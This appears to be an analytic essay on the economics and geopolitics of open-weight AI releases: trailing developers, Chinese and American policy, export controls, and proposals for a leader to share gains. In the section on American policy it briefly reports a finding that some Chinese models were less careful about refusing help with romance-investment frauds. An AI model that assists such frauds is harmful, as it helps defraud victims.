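Both leaders kept their models closed, as predicted, but so did four of the six developers behind them. Alibaba announced within days that its next model, Qwen 3.8 Max, would be open, and Meta made its promise about Spark 1.2 in August. By the end of the summer, four of the six had opened or promised to open a leading model, so the result depends heavily on which month is examined.

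The complement theory, that companies give away AI to help their other businesses, explains this ranking no better. Google, Meta and Alibaba have huge businesses that free AI could help, yet as of July all three kept their best models closed. Moonshot and Z.ai, which depend much more on selling AI itself, kept theirs open. A shortage of chips explains the pattern better. Moonshot and Z.ai are small Chinese companies that can't buy enough hardware to serve the world, while the other three own some of the largest data centers anywhere. The two companies also have to win over foreign customers who might not trust a Chinese supplier with their data but will run its model on their own machines. With only six trailing developers, either explanation could fit by chance.

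Alibaba stopped publishing its leading models earlier in 2026 but has since resumed. Stratechery suspects that it resumed because President Xi Jinping endorsed open AI in a speech, so the decision may have had little to do with Alibaba's position in the race.

Other cases contradict the prediction. Anthropic was behind OpenAI for most of 2023 and never published a model's weights. The French company Mistral began with open models, then kept some of its best ones closed without having taken the lead. DeepSeek stayed open when R1 brought it almost level with the leaders.

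The prediction could still hold if it depended on a developer's chance of winning later rather than its current rank. The better that chance, the more a developer would have to earn from a release to justify it. Meta might have closed Muse Spark in April because it believed its expensive new laboratory would catch up, and partly reopened in August because it had become less hopeful. This is plausible, but outsiders can't observe a company's estimate of its own chances. If they infer that estimate from whether the company publishes, the theory fits any decision and so can't be used to predict one.

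OpenAI planned such a switch in advance. In a 2016 email that the company later published during its dispute with Elon Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, because it helped with recruitment. The main reason he gave for closing later was safety, since a reckless competitor with more hardware could use OpenAI's published work. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, when language models earned little, and kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, when it had a clear lead and a product to sell. This sequence matches the email, but it doesn't show whether safety or profit was the stronger reason.

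The prediction is better at explaining which models get published than which companies publish them. OpenAI, Google and Meta publish good models but keep their best, for which they can charge the most. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the important exceptions, because they publish their flagship models. The decisive test would come if one of them took a clear lead or got all the chips it wanted. If both happened and it still published its flagship models, that would be hard to explain except by a belief in openness.

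### The open letter and Ball's objection

K3 also set off a public argument about whether the United States should restrict open models. On July 24, 2026, technology companies defended open models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google, SpaceX and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed later than others and that the letter was an attempt to prevent a ban.

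The signers argue that open weights let businesses use advanced AI without paying "frontier-model prices for every task", keep customers from depending on one supplier, and prevent the gains from AI being concentrated in a few hands. They concede that a developer permanently loses control of the weights it releases, and that others can modify a released model in ways that are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also leak or fail, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared training data and tests, and to avoid early restrictions. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

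Many of the signers sell products that complement AI models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and dozens of smaller signers host open models or build products on them. Cheaper AI models lower these companies' costs or bring them more customers. Microsoft has another reason, according to Stratechery, because the leading AI developers are starting to compete with its software. The letter therefore comes close to a collective call for the leading developers to earn less, although its stated aim is wider access. Signing it didn't commit anyone to publish a model, which may be why Google and OpenAI could sign while keeping their best models closed.

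Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had taken the opposite side the week before. In a post about K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He argued that they discourage investment in frontier AI and that a world that relied on them would end in "full AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that this means the state would have to provide AI as public infrastructure, and replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value.

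Interconnects accepts the economic half of Ball's argument. Free models reduce what closed developers can charge, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors who expect lower profits will also invest less. In the earlier price example, a leader that lost revenue to a free model could still want to build a better one, but Ball worries that it may be unable to pay for it.

Stratechery doubts that the leaders are in such danger. Even if customers saw different models' work as interchangeable, the company with the lowest costs would still make money. If the hosts of a free model spend $20 on a job that a leader can do for $10, and customers need both suppliers, the price has to be about $20 and the leader keeps about $10 per job. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have some of the lowest costs for work of a given quality, because their models need fewer tokens and they serve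 so many customers. Both companies also spent much more on research in the year of R1's release, though Ball could answer that K3 is a more direct substitute for what they sell.

Interconnects welcomes the slowdown that Ball fears, because it would give society more time to deal with dangerous capabilities and leave less power with a few companies. It doesn't expect the slowdown to be large enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Interconnects signed the letter, so its author has also taken a side in the dispute.

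### Why companies' explanations are weak evidence

Within about two weeks, an OpenAI executive warned that open models lead to communism, the company's president Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026), and the company signed the letter. These positions aren't strictly contradictory. Interconnects describes Ball as personally in favor of open models, and a person can oppose a ban on open models while expecting them to do harm. But OpenAI's statements can be quoted as evidence that it is for openness or against it.

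In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate. A company can conveniently cite safety to keep a profitable model closed, or freedom to publish one that wouldn't have sold well. The company may be sincere, but listeners learn little from its stated reason because it would have given the same one if it had only been thinking of money.

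Denial is an especially hard motive to detect from public statements. A company that admitted giving away a product to ruin a competitor would look spiteful and might give that competitor evidence for an antitrust case. Executives with this motive would therefore keep quiet about it, so their silence doesn't show whether they have it. The motive may come out only in a court case, as it did with Microsoft's free browser.

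## Statements and conduct of governments: releasing, withholding and sharing AI

A company that gives away its best model has to find another way to pay its staff, but a government can cover the cost with taxes. A government may also want a rival to lose even if nobody earns anything from it, because states compete partly for relative power and a setback for one can help another.

### Why a state might release when a company wouldn't

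In the earlier inequality for spoiler releases, θ was the value that a trailing competitor places on each $1 the leader loses. If a release shrinks the prize but earns nothing, it is worthwhile only when θ is above p / (1 − p), where p is the competitor's chance of winning. A company with θ = 0.05 should therefore release only if its chance is below about 5%. A state that cares only about its position relative to one rival has θ = 1, so it should release whenever its chance is below 50%. Governments also trade with their rivals, so relative position is not their only concern.

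A company earns a little more for each improvement over the free alternative, but a government that fears a decisive lead may think that small gaps hardly matter until one country is far enough ahead to defeat everyone else.

A free model can discourage a company from joining the race but encourage a government to join. Suppose a company and a government would each have to spend 20 for a 5% chance at a prize worth 100. Neither does, because the expected gain is only 5. Then someone publishes a nearly current model, researchers at both learn from it, and the same 20 now buys a 30% chance. The free model has also cut the commercial prize to a third, so the company can expect about 10 and stays out. The government joins because it wants protection from a decisive lead, which is still worth 100 to it, so it can expect 30.

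The jump from 5% to 30% is the doubtful step. Researchers learn less from finished weights than from the methods used to produce them, and a government without enough chips couldn't use those methods even if it knew them perfectly. The effect on companies may also be slow, because founders of AI companies tend to be unusually confident and may keep spending long after prices have fallen.

The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so the argument applies more to third countries than to the usual example of a Chinese government that had given up on catching up and then learned from a Western open model. Some third countries may use free models instead of racing. Singapore's national AI program built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). This is a sensible choice for a country that wants a capable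 model and has no plan to reach the frontier.

### What Chinese leaders have said about openness

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He said that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this line came from the first of four "views" in the speech, and that the second called for "security and controllability". Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

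China's national AI plan of 2017 shows a long-standing official preference for openness, but nobody was then deciding whether to publish a frontier language model. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, writes that the plan made "open-weight sharing" one of its four basic principles, which can't be quite right. Webster notes that Google's paper on the transformer had come out only days before the plan, and that "open source" then meant sharing software and research in general.

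Later documents are mostly about poorer countries. A 2023 initiative on AI governance called for helping developing countries close the AI gap, and a 2025 action plan repeated the call. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Xi offered AI as an "international public good" and warned that unequal access could cause "new historical injustices".

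None of the passages that these analysts quote mentions taking revenue from American companies. State media have been more combative. Lim and Wen describe commentaries that accuse the United States of building an "AI Iron Curtain", and one that proposes "another order" based on open-source AI. Even these are complaints about American control of AI, not plans to make American AI unprofitable.

### Denial, adoption, chips or the companies' own choice

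Some analysts still think the strategy is partly to deny revenue to American competitors. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) list five motives that reinforce each other, including a drive to undermine the revenue of American frontier laboratories. Webster is more tentative. He thinks good publicity and wide use might be reason enough for the government to allow releases, but adds that cheap open models also give Chinese leaders a way to challenge American companies' business if they want to retaliate for chip controls.

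Two American think tanks describe a similar threat without attributing it to a Chinese plan. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capability at a fraction of the cost. Both claims concern effects, which may be unintended. DeepSeek's chief executive said his company had started a price war without meaning to, and a government could likewise hurt American companies while pursuing something else.

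Adoption abroad is a better-documented aim. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries given open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Zhang isn't a government official, but his argument fits the official emphasis on developing countries. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The report describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

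The two aims would lead to different conduct. A state that only wanted to destroy American revenue would want as many American customers as possible to switch to free models, and wouldn't care whose models they were. A state seeking influence would care a great deal about whose model people used, and might favor friendly countries. China's recent export proposals, described below, promise easier terms for members of WAICO, which fits the aim of influence better.

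A shortage of computing power gives the Chinese government another reason to support open weights. Cheung and Wang estimate that America's four biggest technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents spent less than $40 billion. They argue that Chinese officials support open weights partly to make up for the shortage, since developers around the world then improve the models on their own machines. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their chips and software to a model without waiting for its developer. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

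These benefits don't show that the government started the policy. Graylin calls China's open models "an emergent outcome of commercial competition, not a directed national strategy", and writes that neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek had invented before January 2025. ByteDance, one of the country's largest AI companies, keeps its Doubao models closed, which would be open disobedience if officials had ordered companies to open their models. Alibaba's managers and engineers reportedly argued over whether to publish everything. A manager at Z.ai gave a simpler reason for publishing, that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning they won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers.

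Graylin doesn't think the Chinese companies are fully independent of the government. He says it recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and Stratechery suspects that Xi's speech persuaded Alibaba to publish again. Most plausibly, companies began publishing their models for their own reasons, and officials then found that this served several government goals. Lower American profits may be a welcome side effect, but there is little evidence that they are the main purpose.

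A government intent on denial would also have to accept that American companies can use any weights released. Graylin notes that the coding company Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and he expects most Chinese advances to reach American products quickly. If he is right, Chinese developers would in effect be doing free research for their competitors.

### China's limits on release

In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip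 Technology*).

Chinese legal scholars had already been discussing rules that depend on how sensitive a model is. At a May meeting convened by a court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of regulation. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic open-source technology, would need a security assessment for frontier technology, and generally could not publish technology that bears on national security.

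On October 16, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, and require a license to export tools that help find security flaws. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese state media report, the bans would also cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve the military or core government work.

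The controls are much looser for open release. The commerce ministry told journalists that developers who open-source AI technology would get automatic licenses, approved almost as soon as they report the export (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and so would access through a website, an app or an API, which lets customers' software use a model on the developer's servers. Installing a restricted model on someone else's computers abroad would count as an export. Officials could therefore stop a release at the point of publication, because the controls no longer apply once the weights are public.

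The export bans and licenses are still a proposal. The public could comment until November 15, and the ministries have to issue a final list before the new categories apply. But one part took effect immediately, on October 16, and requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

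Registration hasn't stopped releases so far. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download at the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the government is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

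A trailing competitor is likely to become less willing to publish as it catches up, and the draft may be an early sign of this. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times that updated controls would keep other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. A country worries about this when it has inventions worth protecting. But the published AI bans focus on cyberattacks and state secrets, which a government would want to control whatever its position in the race.

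Webster suggests why Chinese officials may feel able to wait before restricting open models. If the best Chinese open models are about six months behind, American developers will probably run into new dangers first. Chinese officials could then block the next release or require safeguards. Waiting would no longer work if China took the lead, or if American companies kept both their best models and their accidents secret.

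### American chip controls

The United States is ahead, and its main method is to deny China the means to compete. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI and the machines that make them. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the restrictions as a shock to Chinese developers. Export controls lower China's chance of winning the race but, unlike a spoiler release, do not reduce the value of winning.

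Chip controls that lower a rival's chance of winning give it more reason to publish its models. In the earlier example with a prize of 90, a trailing developer with a 30% chance of winning had to earn more than 18 from a release to justify it. If chip controls cut its chance to 10%, that threshold falls to 6. A shortage of chips also makes outside help more valuable. The United States may therefore have encouraged the open Chinese models that its companies now compete with.

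Whether the controls do more good than harm depends on how much they slow China down. AsiaOne's report says they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Graylin accepts that controls on chip-making equipment have limited Chinese companies in the short run, but thinks they have also sped up China's efforts to replace American technology. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that scarcity makes Chinese companies more dependent on their government, so tighter controls give them more reason to follow its priorities.

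The US both loosened and tightened its controls on China's access to AI chips in 2026. In January, new licensing rules made it possible again to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. By spring, though, the US commerce secretary's remarks suggested that China had bought none, and Graylin notes that the Chinese government requires its companies to get approval before buying them. In November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips, CNAS (2026) reports. The rule addresses a gap in the controls, since a Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country.

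### American policy on open models

American strategy for most of a decade has been to stay ahead by controlling access to key technologies, according to an August 2026 article in Just Security, a law and policy website. Chip controls don't work on published model weights, because anyone can download them and there is no supplier to control. The table shows which American measures have legal force.

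| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Controls on exporting advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China (October 2022) | In force, with changes since |
| License requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models (January 2025) | Rescinded two days before it was due to take effect |
| Rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips (November 2026) | Issued as an interim final rule |
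| Encouragement of American open models in the *AI Action Plan* (July 2025) | Policy, with no duty on developers |
| Senator Josh Hawley's ban on trading AI models with China | Bill |
| Ban or label based on a model's country of origin | Under discussion in July 2026 |

The rescinded requirement would have applied worldwide, but it deliberately excluded models whose weights were already public. Cheung and Wang conclude that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. According to Just Security, Hawley's bill would fill that gap by prohibiting imports and exports of AI models, including open ones.

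Supporters of restrictions argue that Chinese models are both unsafe and unfair competition. Another August article in Just Security reports that American models refused nearly all requests to help with romance-investment frauds, while comparable Chinese models were less careful. The article accuses Chinese developers of smuggling chips and distilling American models, and says these developers' models are displacing American open-source developers. It concedes that an American company can inspect an open model and run it on its own machines, so no data go to China, but says this is not enough protection because the models are so complex.

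An American ban on Chinese models would restore some of the profit that a leading developer loses to free models. Suppose the leader could charge $6 a day without a good free competitor and $2 with one, and 40% of its customers are in the United States. A perfectly enforced ban would let it charge an average of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = $3.60. American customers would pay the whole increase, while foreign companies could still use the cheaper models. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since a company can modify a Chinese model and rename it.

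The *AI Action Plan* instead encourages American developers to publish their own models. This could win back foreign users who want open weights, but it would not restore the leaders' prices. Opponents worry that it would also give American technology to China for free. A separate Just Security article on the chip dispute argues that secrecy offers limited protection because Chinese companies can distill closed models. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because distillation usually produces an imperfect copy, while a company that downloads the weights has the model itself.

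### When the leader shares

A leader can also give things away to calm the race, by making second place more attractive to its rivals.

The winner doesn't have to hand over an enormous amount to make mutual restraint stable. In Abraham and colleagues' game, finishing first was worth 100 and finishing second 20. The two countries raced because the gain from racing, 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16, exceeded the loss of 10 from the danger. If both countries promise in advance that the winner will hand over 16, first place is worth 84 and second place 36. The gain from racing then falls to 0.2 × (84 − 36) = 9.6, which is less than 10, so mutual restraint becomes stable, but only if each side believes the promise.

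The simplest proposal is to share money. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Other proposals would share access to models, or the chips and knowledge needed to build them. Graylin wants the United States and China to first spread today's AI through their economies, then pursue far more powerful AI jointly once they understand its risks better. He would also encourage American laboratories to release open models in China that match Chinese ones.

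Nuclear energy is the best-known precedent. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", and the United States then supplied other countries with research reactors and training in return for promises not to build weapons. Many countries kept their promises, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

The main objection to sharing AI is that it can shrink the leader's lead. In the earlier race model with public capabilities, the leader's safety was its lead divided by enmity, the gap in value between winning and losing. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3. If sharing halves enmity, safety doubles to 0.6. But if the shared technology also halves the lead, safety stays at 0.3, and the leader has given up half its lead without becoming safer. Sharing makes the leader safer only if it shrinks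 enmity by a larger proportion than it shrinks the lead.

A leader should therefore prefer to share things that don't help a rival build AI, such as income or medicines that AI discovers. Sharing access to a model is riskier because it allows distillation, and sharing weights or chips is riskier still. But a rival has the least reason to trust the gifts that are safest for the leader, because the leader can stop sending money at any time but can't take back weights. A winner with a decisive lead could break any promise, so an offer of future income should do little to reassure a rival that expects such a winner.

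Existing programs don't really test the idea, because neither the United States nor China is sharing AI with the other. WAICO offers Chinese AI mainly to developing countries. Its American counterpart, the Pax Silica coalition, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals for its members, which don't include China. These programs may reduce the members' need to build frontier AI, but they give the two countries no reason to slow down.

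In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. Sharing a warning through that channel gives away much less than sharing an AI model, but a rival can still learn from it how far the other side has come, as in Ding's model of safety announcements.
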